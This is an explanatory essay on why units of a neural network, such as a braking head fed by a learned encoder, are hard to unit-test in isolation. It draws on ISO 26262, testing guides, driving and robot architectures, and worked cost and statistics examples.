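# Why some neural-network units cannot be tested in isolation

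## Unit tests, stand-ins and learned representations

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with what its designers wanted. Engineers usually test the smallest parts first, then parts joined together, then the whole program. Developers of cars, aircraft and railways, where a fault can injure people, usually follow safety standards built around this order. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, make the earliest tests difficult because one part of a network often takes as input a long array of numbers produced by another part, and nobody designed the meaning of those numbers.

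### The V-model and its test levels

The *Certified Tester Foundation Level* syllabus (2024) from ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, defines the usual test levels. A unit test, also called a component test, exercises one component in isolation. An integration test exercises the interfaces and interactions between components. A system test covers the behaviour of the entire product. In projects with fixed stages, a team often has to finish one level before starting the next.

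The V-model sets these levels opposite the stages of design. Down the left arm of the V, engineers turn a broad requirement into an architecture, meaning a division into parts, and then into a detailed design for each part. They write the code at the bottom. Up the right arm they test each unit against its own design, the joined units against the architecture, and the finished software against the requirement. For a car that must brake for pedestrians, the pairs might look like this:

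| Design level | What the engineers write down | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The car brakes for a pedestrian in its path | System test: run the complete software on a track or in a simulator |
| Architecture | The detector passes the type, distance and closing speed of the nearest object to the braking function | Integration test: run the detector and the braking function together |
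| Unit design | The braking function returns "brake" if a pedestrian is less than 3 seconds away | Unit test: run the braking function alone |

The pairing gives testers a written standard for every test. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* contrasts this with running the whole system, patching whatever fails and running it again. The software part of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, follows the V-model (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*).

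### Why engineers test a unit alone

The reason handbooks give most often for unit testing is that it finds errors early. According to NASA's *SWE-062*, the unit-testing page of the agency's software handbook, a team that tests each unit on the full range of inputs, including extreme, invalid and empty ones, will have fewer problems when it combines the units. The page cites the Mars Polar Lander, whose developers missed logic errors in a timer because their tests had not covered all the values that the parameters could take in operation.

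The related claim that late repairs cost far more than early ones has weaker support. NASA says a repair before deployment is 10 to 100 times cheaper than one after delivery. The Google engineer Bender, in *Testing Overview*, says the cost rises exponentially in many cases. But Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort. They also traced nearly every citation of the effect to one 1981 book and works related to it. All 171 projects used the same development method, so the result may not hold for every team, and a spacecraft in flight is hard to repair whatever is true of the average project. A better reason to look for faults in braking software early is that any fault left at delivery shows up on the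 road.

A unit test also narrows the search for a fault. If the complete car fails to brake in a trial, the cause may be the camera, the detector, the braking rule or the brakes. A tester who runs the braking function alone, on an input known to be correct, can trace any failure to that function. Bender recounts that engineers at Google at first favoured tests of whole systems, but moved to smaller and smaller tests because the large ones were slow, unreliable and hard to debug.

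*Mock Deep Testing* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues) gives an example from machine learning in which the units were data preparation and model design. A small network for predicting the selling price of trucks had an error of "not a number" from the start of training. Missing values in the data cause that symptom, and so does a learning rate (the size of the correction steps in training) that is too high. A simple substitute network trained on the real data showed the same symptom, which pointed to the data. Training the real network on synthetic data then revealed a separate fault. Its training settings were badly chosen, which made the error swing up and down. The missing values had masked this fault when the real network was trained on the real data.

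Unit tests have their clearest advantage in testing conditions that hardly ever arise in a whole system. Graves, also writing from Google, notes in *Larger Testing* that the number of distinct end-to-end scenarios can grow exponentially or combinatorially as a system gains parts. No team can run them all. A tester who controls a single unit's input can write the rare case directly instead of waiting for the right traffic, weather and sensor fault to coincide.

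### Stubs and mocks in ordinary software

Few units run entirely by themselves. A braking function needs data about what lies ahead, and in the car those data come from a detector. U.S. Air Force guidance on unit testing tells developers to use stubs, drivers or mockups in place of the missing data. A stub is a piece of code that returns fixed answers. In the programming language Python, a stub for the detector and a test that uses it take a few lines:

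```python
def should_brake(detector):
    kind, distance_m, closing_mps = detector.nearest_object()
    return kind == "pedestrian" and distance_m / closing_mps < 3.0

class StubDetector:
    def nearest_object(self):
        return "pedestrian", 12.0, 5.0

assert should_brake(StubDetector())
```

The stub supplies "pedestrian, 12 m, closing at 5 m/s". The function divides distance by closing speed to get the time until impact, 12 / 5 = 2.4 seconds, and returns "brake" because 2.4 is below 3. The test needs no camera or pedestrian, so the tester can vary one number at a time. At 15 m the time is exactly 3 seconds and the function does not return "brake", so the tester can ask the designer whether that is intended. At a closing speed of zero, as when the car is already stopped at a crossing, the function divides by zero and the program crashes. The tester can find this fault with one more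 line of test code, while a good deal of test driving could miss it if a measured speed of exactly zero is uncommon.

Programmers distinguish stubs from mocks, though they often use the words loosely. Fowler explained in *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) that a mock has expectations about the calls it should receive. For instance, a mock of the brake controller would make the test fail if the braking function sent its command twice or not at all. "Stand-in" is a broader term for anything that replaces a missing part in a test, including recorded data.

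How far a test with a stand-in can be trusted depends on how closely the stand-in behaves like the real part, which Trenk and Bly call fidelity in *Test Doubles*. They report that heavy use of mocks at Google produced tests that needed constant upkeep and rarely found bugs, and that many engineers there now prefer the real part when it is fast, gives repeatable results and is simple to set up. One cause of the trouble, according to Graves, is that the engineer who writes a mock usually did not write the part it replaces and can be wrong about how that part behaves.

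A stand-in does not have to match the real component in every respect, though. Trenk and Bly give the example of a hash function, which turns a piece of data into a code. A fake hash function may return different codes from the real one, so long as each input gets its own code, because a test is unlikely to depend on anything else. The fake can differ in this way only because somebody has decided what the rest of the program may rely on. The stub detector works for the same reason. Its designer fixed the order of the three values, the units of measurement and the meaning of the word "pedestrian", so any tester who knows the convention can write a valid input.

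Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much testing depends on such a specification. They took the test methods that ISO 26262 recommends and weighted each by the strength of the recommendation. For a component with no specification, about 52 per cent of the methods remained usable, even assuming engineers could read its inner workings. For a component with a specification but unreadable workings, the figure was 97 per cent. The scores rest on the two researchers' own judgement of each method, but by this measure, not knowing what a unit's inputs and outputs should be limits testing far more than not being able to see inside it.

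### Layers, encoders and heads

In the simplest case, a neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. The resulting array goes to the next layer. A training program sets the weights. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but unless they add a special constraint, they do not choose what any particular number in the middle of the chain represents.

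A cut somewhere in the middle of the chain divides the layers into an encoder before the cut and a head after it. The encoder, which is upstream, turns raw data such as a camera image into an intermediate array called a learned representation, or embedding. The head, which is downstream, turns that array into a result.

Commercial driving systems contain such joints. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned embeddings as the interface between components of the company's driving model, with training corrections passing back through the whole model. The model also produces structured outputs such as objects and elements of the road map. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a "sensor fusion encoder" that takes in data from cameras, lidar (ranging by laser) and radar and outputs objects and sensor embeddings. A decoder later in the chain produces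 driving actions and predictions about other road users. An embedding is much harder to imitate than a list of objects, the kind of output that the stub detector imitated.

### The braking example

Suppose a network replaces both the detector and the hand-written braking rule. Its input is a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. The encoder turns these into an array of 256 × 64 × 64 = 1,048,576 numbers, arranged as a grid of 64 by 64 cells over the image with 256 numbers in each cell. Each cell covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, but its numbers generally also depend on the pixels around that patch. The head takes in the whole array and produces a single number between 0 and 1, and the car brakes if that number is above 0.5.

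To run this head alone, a tester needs to give it an array. A single image contains no speed, so the earlier test case is reduced to "pedestrian at 12 m". The tester cannot write even this case into the array, because the array has no element for the distance or the type of object. The information the head uses to tell a near pedestrian from a far one may be spread over thousands of the numbers, mixed with information about the road surface, the light and the parked cars.

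Only the encoder can produce the array, and a person cannot tell by looking at its million numbers whether they are right. Size alone is not the obstacle. An image with 786,432 pixel values is also too large to type in, but a tester can produce one by photographing a mannequin 12 m from a camera, and can see at a glance whether it came out right.

A pedestrian at 12 m can also produce many different arrays. The pedestrian may wear a dark coat or a yellow one, or stand half behind a van in the rain, and each image gives a different array. A tester working by hand would need to know which arrays correspond to a pedestrian at 12 m. Salay and Czarnecki describe the same difficulty with the input images. Rules can capture only part of what makes something a pedestrian, they write, which is one reason developers train on examples instead of programming from a specification.

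Deciphering one network's array would also not help much with another network. If an engineer reordered the 256 numbers in every cell, in the same way across the grid, and rearranged the head's input weights to match, the car would brake exactly as before on every image, but the array for "pedestrian at 12 m" would be different. There are 256! such orderings (256 × 255 × 254 and so on down to 1), a number with 507 digits, and ordinary training does not favour any one of them. By contrast, twelve metres is 12.0 in every program that measures in metres. Networks can also differ far more than this. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce networks that behave alike but have very different structures, even when the training examples are the same.

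Can a tester still examine such a head by itself, with reasonable effort and with inputs that resemble the encoder's real output? If not, should the first serious test wait until the two networks run together?

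## What counts as a unit in a neural network

Whether a tester can examine a head by itself depends on where engineers divide the network. The obvious place to divide the braking network is between the encoder and the head, but engineers could also leave it whole or divide it at every layer. If a unit is the smallest part that somebody specifies and tests by itself, a division is useful when the resulting part has an input that people can describe. The tester must be able to name the situation the input represents, such as "pedestrian at 12 m", and prepare or check the input without running another network. A tester can do this with a photograph of a mannequin, but not with the encoder's array of 1,048,576 numbers.

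### Five places to cut

| Cut | What the unit takes in | Can a tester prepare the input without another network? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Whole network | Sensor data, such as camera images | Yes, with a camera or a simulator |
| (b) Head on a frozen encoder | An array from an encoder whose weights no longer change | No |
| (c) Modules trained jointly | Arrays whose meaning the modules' shared training set | No |
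| (d) Single layer or neuron | The output of the layer before it | No |
| (e) Planner after an object detector | A list of objects with types, positions and speeds | Yes, by typing it |

A frozen encoder and a jointly trained one both produce arrays that nobody can read, but retraining one head affects the others only when the encoder is trained jointly. Suppose three heads, for braking, steering and reading signs, share a frozen encoder. Retraining the braking head does not change the inputs or weights of the other two, so their outputs stay the same. In joint training, corrections from the braking error also change the encoder, which alters the array that all three heads receive.

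Single layers and neurons look like natural units because they are the smallest parts of the network. A tester can give a layer any numbers, calculate the products and sums separately, and compare the results. This test finds bugs in the software library that runs the layer, but it cannot show whether the layer's weights help to recognise pedestrians, because nobody has specified what the layer should output for a pedestrian.

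Neurons do serve as units when engineers analyze how a network responds to faults. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of how engineers verify machine learning in safety-critical systems, describes work by Mhamdi and colleagues that assesses the robustness of a complete network by treating individual neurons as units of failure. Salay and colleagues note that engineers can also inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights at random. An engineer can define a neuron's failure without knowing what the neuron contributes, and then observe how that failure affects the output of the whole network.

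A planner that takes in a list of objects is the closest of the five to ordinary software. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each part of a driving system separately and replace one part without assuring the whole system again, provided that each part performs to its specification. But a list that is easy to write may still be unrealistic. Real detectors make mistakes, yet research on motion prediction, the task of forecasting where other road users will go, usually assumes perfect object data, according to Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*.

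Ullrich and colleagues also see a limit to assuring modules separately when the modules depend on each other. A car that plans to change lane may cause the driver behind to slow down, so the prediction of that driver's behaviour depends on the car's plan, which itself depends on the prediction. Every value passed between the two modules can be permissible even when the reasoning as a whole is wrong. The object list therefore solves the problem of writing an input, but some faults still won't show up in a unit test.

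### Structure that emerges from training

In ISO 26262, a software architecture is a hierarchy of components and their interactions. Salay and colleagues say this matters for safety because human assessors can understand a complex system more easily in parts, and because engineers can use formal methods that build a proof about the system from proofs about its components. In 2017 they asked what happens to this hierarchy when one network does the whole task, as in a network by Bojarski and colleagues that turned raw sensor data into steering commands with no separate lane detector or path planner.

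A researcher might find a group of neurons in a trained end-to-end network that respond to lane markings, for example. Salay and colleagues allowed for this but objected that the group exists only because training happened to produce it, and that training on a slightly different set of examples can change the structure arbitrarily. A team could write a test plan for the "lane-marking unit" and find after the next retraining that the network no longer contained one. Salay and colleagues concluded that the unit level, in the sense of a distinct part that engineers can develop independently of the architecture, "no longer exists". They recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end networks.

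The layers do not supply the missing hierarchy. Salay and colleagues call them a generic execution layer because training implements the function. One recent example is Helix 2.5, the latest version of the control model for Figure's humanoid robots, released in September 2026. According to the company, as reported in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), pretraining on a large new dataset raised the zero-shot success rate (success without collecting data or fine-tuning for the particular home or objects) from 9 to 56 per cent. The architecture, task-specific training data and training method stayed the same, so a diagram of the layers would not show the change.

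Salay and colleagues argued this point from how training works and did not measure how much the internal structure changes from one training run to the next, so "arbitrarily" may be too strong a word for how it changes in many networks. Still, anyone who bases a safety argument on an internal structure has to show that the next release will also have it.

Borg and colleagues met the same difficulty in six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry. The workshops left open whether ISO 26262 should treat a deep network as "an individual software unit or a component". In the standard, a component can contain several units. If the network is a unit, the standard's requirements for units apply, including inspecting the code and measuring how much of it the tests have run. An assessor learns little about a network from these checks, because its behaviour lies in its weights. If the network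 is a component made of units, somebody has to identify the units, and the structure that Salay and colleagues describe is too unstable for that.

Engineers could largely avoid choosing what counted as a unit in the animal detector. It took in images and reported whether an animal was present, so they could test it as a whole and connect it to conventional software. Since then, developers have put much more of the driving task inside networks and have deliberately divided those networks into connected parts.

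### Driving systems with learned joints

Chauffeur, an open-source steering network, contains such a joint. An image encoder turns each camera frame into an array of features. A recurrent part, which carries information from one moment to the next, takes in a series of these arrays and produces a steering angle. The joint has a fixed place and size, so a programmer can easily separate the two parts. But to run the recurrent part alone, a tester needs a sequence of feature arrays that change as they would on a real drive. The recurrent part's memory is also an array whose meaning comes from training, so to start a test in the middle of a bend, the tester must supply a plausible memory as well as plausible features. By the criterion above, the complete Chauffeur network is a testable unit, but its recurrent part is not.

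Commercial systems have grown far larger. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced everything from camera input to vehicle controls with a single neural network and removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They add that the carmaker Rivian and the chipmaker Nvidia are taking a similar approach, and that end-to-end learning is becoming a dominant commercial strategy. Ullrich and colleagues, writing two months earlier, found that most deployed systems were still modular. Both accounts can be right if manufacturers' plans have changed faster than the cars on the road. Ullrich and colleagues also describe Tesla differently, grouping it with Wayve, a British developer, among companies that combine modules with end-to-end training. An outsider may not be able to tell how many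 joints a commercial network has, let alone what passes through them.

The object list discards information, which is one reason to give it up. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, observes that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label for each object, leaving out context that could improve the driving decision. A pedestrian looking at a phone and one looking at the car may produce identical entries. A learned representation can keep the difference if doing so reduced the error in training.

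Many research designs pass a mixture of readable and unreadable information between their parts. Ullrich and colleagues classified the internal interfaces of 29 driving designs. Nine passed only explicit information, such as predicted trajectories or maps of occupied space, three passed only implicit, learned information, and 17 passed both. The mixed group includes all five designs they class as modular end-to-end planners.

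A common mixed interface uses queries, which are arrays that one module uses to extract relevant information from another's output. This mechanism, called attention, weights each piece of information according to the current scene. UniAD, a 2023 design, has separate queries for the map, tracked objects, their future motion and occupied space. A tester may therefore know that a particular array concerns the van ahead but not how its numbers encode the van's speed. Because the weights change from scene to scene, the tester also cannot assume that the same information always passes between the modules.

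These designs partly resolve the objection from 2017. Their modules have names, and retraining does not move the boundaries between them, so a test plan can refer to "the motion module" across releases. But the meaning of the arrays passed between modules still emerges from training, so an array saved from one release may mean something else in the next.

An interface can stay readable under joint training. In DiffStack, another of the 29 designs, training corrections flow through the modules, but the modules pass each other predicted trajectories, which a person can draw. The problem in the table's third row arises when joint training is combined with a learned representation. Some developers are moving from a readable interface towards that combination. NVIDIA presented LCDrive, a driving model that replaces reasoning in text with compact learned representations so that it runs faster on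 the car's computer. A tester could read and write the text but can't do the same with the representations that replace it.

### Robots with a latent vector inside

*Helix* describes the two networks in a robot control model that the company Figure introduced in 2025. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, trained on images and text from the internet. It takes in camera images, the robot's state and a spoken or written command, and produces what Figure calls "a single continuous latent vector", a learned representation of the task. System 1, with 80 million weights, uses that vector, its own camera images and readings of the robot's state to move the robot's upper body.

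System 1 has three inputs. A tester can get the images from a camera and the state from the robot's joints, but only System 2, a network almost 90 times the size of System 1, can produce the vector. The inputs must also be consistent. A vector that System 2 produced for a ketchup bottle on the left is the wrong input for an image with the bottle on the right, even if every number in both is normal.

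A test of System 1 must also match the robot's timing. System 2 runs 7 to 9 times a second and System 1 runs 200 times, so System 1 uses each vector for roughly 22 to 29 motor commands. Figure trained the networks with a matching delay between their inputs. Pairing every image with a fresh vector would test System 1 under conditions that never occur on the robot.

Training links the two networks closely. Corrections for errors in System 1's movements pass back through the vector into System 2, so a change to the motor network can alter what the vision-language model produces. Engineers can still work on the design of either network without finding a common format for observations or actions, which is why Figure lists "separation of concerns" among the advantages of this architecture.

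Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes the next major version, which adds a third network, System 0, to keep the robot balanced and send commands to its motors 1,000 times a second. System 1 still receives vectors from System 2, but it now sends System 0 a target position for each joint of the body. An engineer can write these targets by hand, such as bending the left knee to 40 degrees. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. The boundary between System 1 and System 0 therefore meets the criterion, while the one between System 2 and System 1 still fails it, although both boundaries connect learned networks.

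Nvidia's GR00T robot models have changed more. In *GR00T N1* (2025), a vision-language model passed its outputs to a diffusion transformer, a network that produces motor actions by gradually refining random noise. NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) kept this division, and its action network used attention to draw on the vision-language model's arrays. GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented in November 2026, uses one diffusion transformer to predict both future camera images and the robot's actions (易, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*), so there is no longer an obvious boundary between understanding the scene and choosing the movement.

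A separate reasoning model above GR00T 2 now does the planning and checking. According to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), AI agents can call GR00T 2 through a programming interface to run skills in sequence. This interface has a defined format, so a tester can write a call to it, much as the stub detector supplied "pedestrian, 12 m". Within two years, the boundary most useful to a tester had moved from inside the model to its programming interface.

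### Treating the whole network as the unit

An engineer could reply that these difficulties come from insisting on dividing the network, and that it can be tested whole, like a sorting function. The braking network has a specification that relates input images to a braking decision, and a tester can prepare the images. Developers also have good reasons to build it in one piece. Ullrich and colleagues explain that end-to-end training counteracts errors that accumulate across modules, loss of information between modules, and mismatches between the modules' objectives.

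This reply is right for the animal detector, but for a network that drives the whole car, it removes the problem only by redefining "unit" to mean the whole network. Testing that network still tests the encoder and head together, so the smaller test that the V-model places before integration is still missing. Salay and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the entire architecture is one component. They point out that ISO 26262 guards against this by requiring engineers to limit the size of components and to keep the contents of each closely related.

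Without unit tests, the engineer also has a harder time locating a fault. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in the rain, the encoder may have failed to detect the pedestrian among the reflections, or the head may have misread a good array. The whole network gives the same wrong answer in both cases, so testing it doesn't show which part failed. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are enthusiastic about end-to-end driving, say the older modular design is simpler to debug and lets engineers improve or replace parts independently. If the team fixes the fault by retraining the whole network, any earlier result may change, so they have to run their old tests again.

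Rare inputs also become harder to reach. Suppose the head brakes wrongly on one pattern of numbers, which the encoder produces on one drive in 10,000. A tester who could feed that pattern directly to the head would need a single test, but one who can only choose drives at random needs about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once, since 1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95. Choosing difficult scenes in a simulator can reduce that number, but only if the tester can guess which scenes produce the pattern.

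How much these losses matter depends on who has to guarantee a smaller part of the network. A company that builds, trains and releases the complete network may accept them. A supplier that delivers only the braking head cannot, because it has to show that the head works before the customer connects it to an encoder the supplier may never have run.

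## The argument for testing after integration

The customer could tell the supplier of the braking head to wait, and to test the head only when the real encoder is running in front of it. The case for waiting has five steps:

1. A unit test needs inputs like those the unit will receive in use, and a known correct output for each.
2. A learned representation has no specification apart from the network that produces it.
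3. So the inputs must come from the real upstream network or from an imitation of it.
4. A faithful imitation costs a lot to build, validate and renew, and an unfaithful one gives misleading results.
5. So where the real upstream network is available, testing the two networks together is better.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Standards, testing guides and papers contain parts of it, but they mostly discuss a whole model and the data or program around it. Salay and Czarnecki, for example, assume that machine learning implements single components with well-defined functions, and they exclude end-to-end networks.

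### Where the steps come from

Step 1 is ordinary testing practice. Under ISO 26262, the unit-test environment should be as close as possible to the one in which the software will run. Salay and Czarnecki think learned components may be even more sensitive to a mismatch than programmed ones, because training can fit a network to details of its training environment. A tester also needs to know the right answer for each input. The ISO/IEC (2020) guidelines on testing AI-based systems describe this "test oracle problem" as the main challenge. Isolation makes it worse for the braking head, because nobody can tell from an array without a photograph whether the car should brake.

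The statements closest to step 2 concern whole models. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, railways and the car industry, observes that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical algorithm. It lists specifiability among seven main challenges for certification. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, goes further. It says that in training, the choice of data and of the error measure replaces a written specification, so engineers cannot trace individual pieces of behaviour to individual statements. Extending this to the array inside a network is an inference. If training alone settled what the encoder's numbers mean, the encoder is the only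 complete description of them.

Yan supports this conclusion in *Don't Mock Machine Learning Models In Unit Tests*, calling models "blobs of logic learned from data" and arguing that programmers have to rethink unit testing for them. Yan is writing about the code around a model, though, and some researchers draw the opposite lesson from the same difficulty. In *Mock Deep Testing*, Manke and colleagues used mocks to test data and model separately in 50 programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, even though their own summary, *How do you test the data and the model* (2025), attributes the trouble with isolated tests to the tight coupling of the two. They could do this because a programmer can describe prepared data by its number of columns, its range of values and the absence of missing entries. At the boundary between an encoder and a head, a programmer can describe only the size of the array.

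### Inefficient and unrealistic imitations

Step 4 contains two complaints, and either can be true without the other. A tester can fill the head's input with random numbers in one line of code, but the resulting array resembles no scene. A team could also spend a year training an emulator so good that the head makes the same decisions on the emulator's arrays as on the encoder's. The test results would be sound, but running the encoder might have taken far less work.

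Engineers can settle the complaint about cost by counting hours, and the answer changes when computers get faster or the number of tests grows. To settle the complaint about realism, they have to compare the imitation with the real encoder. An inefficient test wastes money, while an unrealistic one can lead the supplier to retrain a sound head or deliver a faulty one.

A tester can check whether a loan-assessment model treats men and women differently by changing only the applicant's gender and seeing whether the decision changes. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the altered application must be realistic, because otherwise the model may be responding to something odd in the application and not to the gender. The same doubt would arise if a tester changed 50 numbers in the encoder's array and the head stopped braking. Those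 numbers may carry the pedestrian's distance, or the new combination may be one that no street scene produces.

It is also harder to check an imitation array than an imitation image. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, engineers verify and validate a virtual test tool before using it to approve an AI system. For a simulator that supplies images to a perception component, the document suggests several kinds of evidence, including whether human observers can tell simulated scenes from real ones. People cannot judge the encoder's arrays this way, so the tester has to rely on statistical comparisons and on whether the head makes the same decisions with the emulator as with the encoder.

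A trained head may rely on any regularity in the arrays that reduced its error in training, including regularities that no engineer has noticed. A rough imitation of the arrays may still be good enough if, like the fake hash function, it is right in the respects that matter. But the supplier can't know this without experiments on real arrays, because the tester has to show that the head doesn't use a regularity before leaving it out.

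### A worked example of the cost

Suppose a team needs 400 hours to build an emulator and 80 hours to revalidate it for each of 10 versions of the encoder. The total is 400 + 10 × 80 = 1,200 hours, or 120 hours per version. If the emulator saves 0.02 hours (72 seconds) per test, it saves time overall only if the team runs more than 120 / 0.02 = 6,000 tests per version.

In general, with B hours to build the emulator, R hours to revalidate it for each version, V versions and s hours saved per test, the break-even number of tests per version is (B / V + R) / s. Using the emulator for more versions spreads out the building time but doesn't reduce the revalidation time per version. However many versions there are, the team would need more than 80 / 0.02 = 4,000 tests on each to save time. Revalidation is hard to avoid because an emulator of the old encoder may not match the new one. Dussa-Zieger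 and colleagues explain that testers usually have to treat an updated network as a new system.

The result depends most on the time saved. A trained encoder often processes an image in milliseconds. Even System 2, the larger network in Figure's first Helix model, runs at least seven times a second. The table favours the emulator by assuming that it takes no time.

| What the emulator lets the tester skip | Time saved per test | Break-even tests per version |
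|---|---|---|
| Setting up and rendering a scene, then running the encoder | 72 seconds | 6,000 |
| Running an encoder as slow as System 2 | 1/7 second | About 3 million |
| Running a small encoder | 10 milliseconds | About 43 million |

So an emulator that takes the same image as the encoder saves almost no time. To save 72 seconds, it would have to produce the array directly from a description such as "pedestrian at 12 m, dark coat, rain", so that nobody had to render the image. Such an emulator would be much harder to build.

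The calculation treats an hour of an engineer's work as equal to an hour of computing. If the engineer's hour costs 50 times as much, the threshold of 6,000 tests rises to 300,000.

The emulator seems to be the better choice for large test campaigns. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues point out that testers learn little about a model from a single wrong classification, so they need enough cases for a statistically significant result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the head fails less than once in 10,000 scenes, a tester again needs about 30,000 representative tests with no failures. The emulator would require 120 hours but save 0.02 hours per test, or 600 hours over that campaign.

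But those 30,000 tests show how the head behaves on emulated arrays. To claim the same failure rate for the car, the team must also show that the emulator rarely changes the head's decision. It takes about 30,000 comparisons with the real encoder to show, with the same confidence, that the emulator changes the decision in fewer than one in 10,000 scenes. If each comparison requires the scene that the emulator was meant to replace, the comparisons take 600 hours, which cancels the time saved. The emulator can still save time if the team goes on to run many more tests than it needed for the validation, or if it accepts a weaker claim.

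### Tests that need no realistic input

Step 1 is false for some useful tests. The head must accept an array of the agreed size, return a number between 0 and 1, finish in time and fit into the car computer's memory. A few lines of Python, using the machine-learning library PyTorch, check the size and the range with random numbers:

```python
torch.manual_seed(0)
array = torch.randn(1, 256, 64, 64)
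score = braking_head(array)
assert score.shape == (1, 1)
assert 0 <= score.item() <= 1
```

Developers already test this way. The *Unit Test Design Guidelines* for Ludwig, an open-source toolkit for building networks, recommend random input with a fixed seed, so that every run uses the same numbers. Ludwig also has a function that checks that training changes a module's weights. Google's *Production ML systems* suggests running one training step on random data after a change to a program's calls to a machine-learning library. Salay and Czarnecki judge that two of ISO 26262's unit-test methods, interface tests and resource-usage tests, apply directly to learned components.

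Random inputs work for timing because most networks carry out the same multiplications whatever the values are. They work less well for a network that skips some layers on easy inputs, since it may skip more or fewer layers on random inputs than on real ones.

Another such test compares two implementations of the same head. Engineers often convert a trained network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster on a small chip. A tester can give both versions the same arrays and compare the outputs without knowing whether the car should brake. The test needs a tolerance, because rounding and differences between processors can change the results slightly. The input values must also be realistic in size, because an 8-bit number has only 256 levels, which engineers spread over the range they expect. Random values outside that range can make the outputs disagree when they would agree in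 the car.

All these tests share a limit, which Jordan described and Yan took up in *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems*. Ordinary software tests check logic that people wrote, while a trained model also contains logic that it learned from examples. If an engineer replaced all the head's weights with random numbers, the head would still accept the array, return a number between 0 and 1, and take the same time and memory. Its 32-bit and 8-bit versions could also agree, but the head would be useless for braking. Step 1 therefore holds for tests of what the head has learned, which are the tests relevant to whether the car stops.

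### A dataset as the specification

The supplier could object to step 2 by saying that a dataset can serve as a specification. Suppose the dataset contains 50,000 arrays from the encoder, each labelled "brake" or "do not brake". The labels specify what the head should do, and the arrays are examples of its input. Salay and Czarnecki propose something similar for learned components in general. They combine requirements for the dataset, including better coverage of high-risk inputs, with the strongest partial specification that engineers can write.

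They do not regard the dataset as a full replacement for a specification, which can cover infinitely many cases. A dataset covers only the cases in it and may represent the rest badly. All machine learning has this weakness, and developers accept it for images. The array has another weakness, which becomes clear from how engineers specify an image input.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a detector that must recognise stop signs within 80 m in 95 per cent of camera frames. Hawkins defines the detector's input both syntactically, by its format, such as the size and resolution of the images, and semantically, by the conditions in which the car must drive safely. For the braking head, the syntactic definition is easy to write, because the input is an array of 256 × 64 × 64 numbers. The semantic definition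 has to include the encoder, because the array can only be described as whatever this encoder produces from a street scene.

A labelled array is therefore valid for only one version of the encoder. A photograph's label stays correct after retraining, since a pedestrian at 12 m is still a pedestrian at 12 m, but the encoder must process the photograph before the head can use it. A dataset of labelled photographs therefore specifies how the encoder and head should behave together.

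Partial specifications run into the same obstacle. One kind that Salay and Czarnecki describe is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output the same. If a network F reports whether an image x contains a pedestrian, and g is an operation that adds falling snow, then F(g(x)) should equal F(x). Now divide F into an encoder E and a head H, so that F(x) = H(E(x)). The rule becomes

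H(E(g(x))) = H(E(x)).

A tester can add snow to a photograph, darken it or change a coat in it, but has no method for making the corresponding changes directly to the array E(x), so both sides of the equation require the encoder. The tester can make a few other changes directly to the array. For example, if the encoder applies the same weights at every position, moving the image by 8 pixels moves the array by one cell, except near the edges.

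### Proofs over a whole set of inputs

Step 3 assumes that a tester has to obtain individual arrays. With formal verification, an engineer instead defines a set of inputs and uses a program to prove that the output is acceptable for every input in the set. Take a toy head with two inputs, a and b, which brakes if 2a − b is above 0.5. If a lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and b between 0 and 0.3, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. The engineer can therefore prove that the head brakes for all of the infinitely many inputs in that set without running an encoder.

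A formal proof about a network is only as useful as the set of inputs it covers. According to *nn-dependability-kit* (2018), which presents a toolkit for neural networks in automated driving, engineers can apply formal verification if they can formally specify their knowledge of the domain. Its example network uses the bounding boxes of up to ten detected vehicles and information about the car's own lane to select a target vehicle. An engineer can write a rule about such inputs, for example that the network must never select an empty slot.

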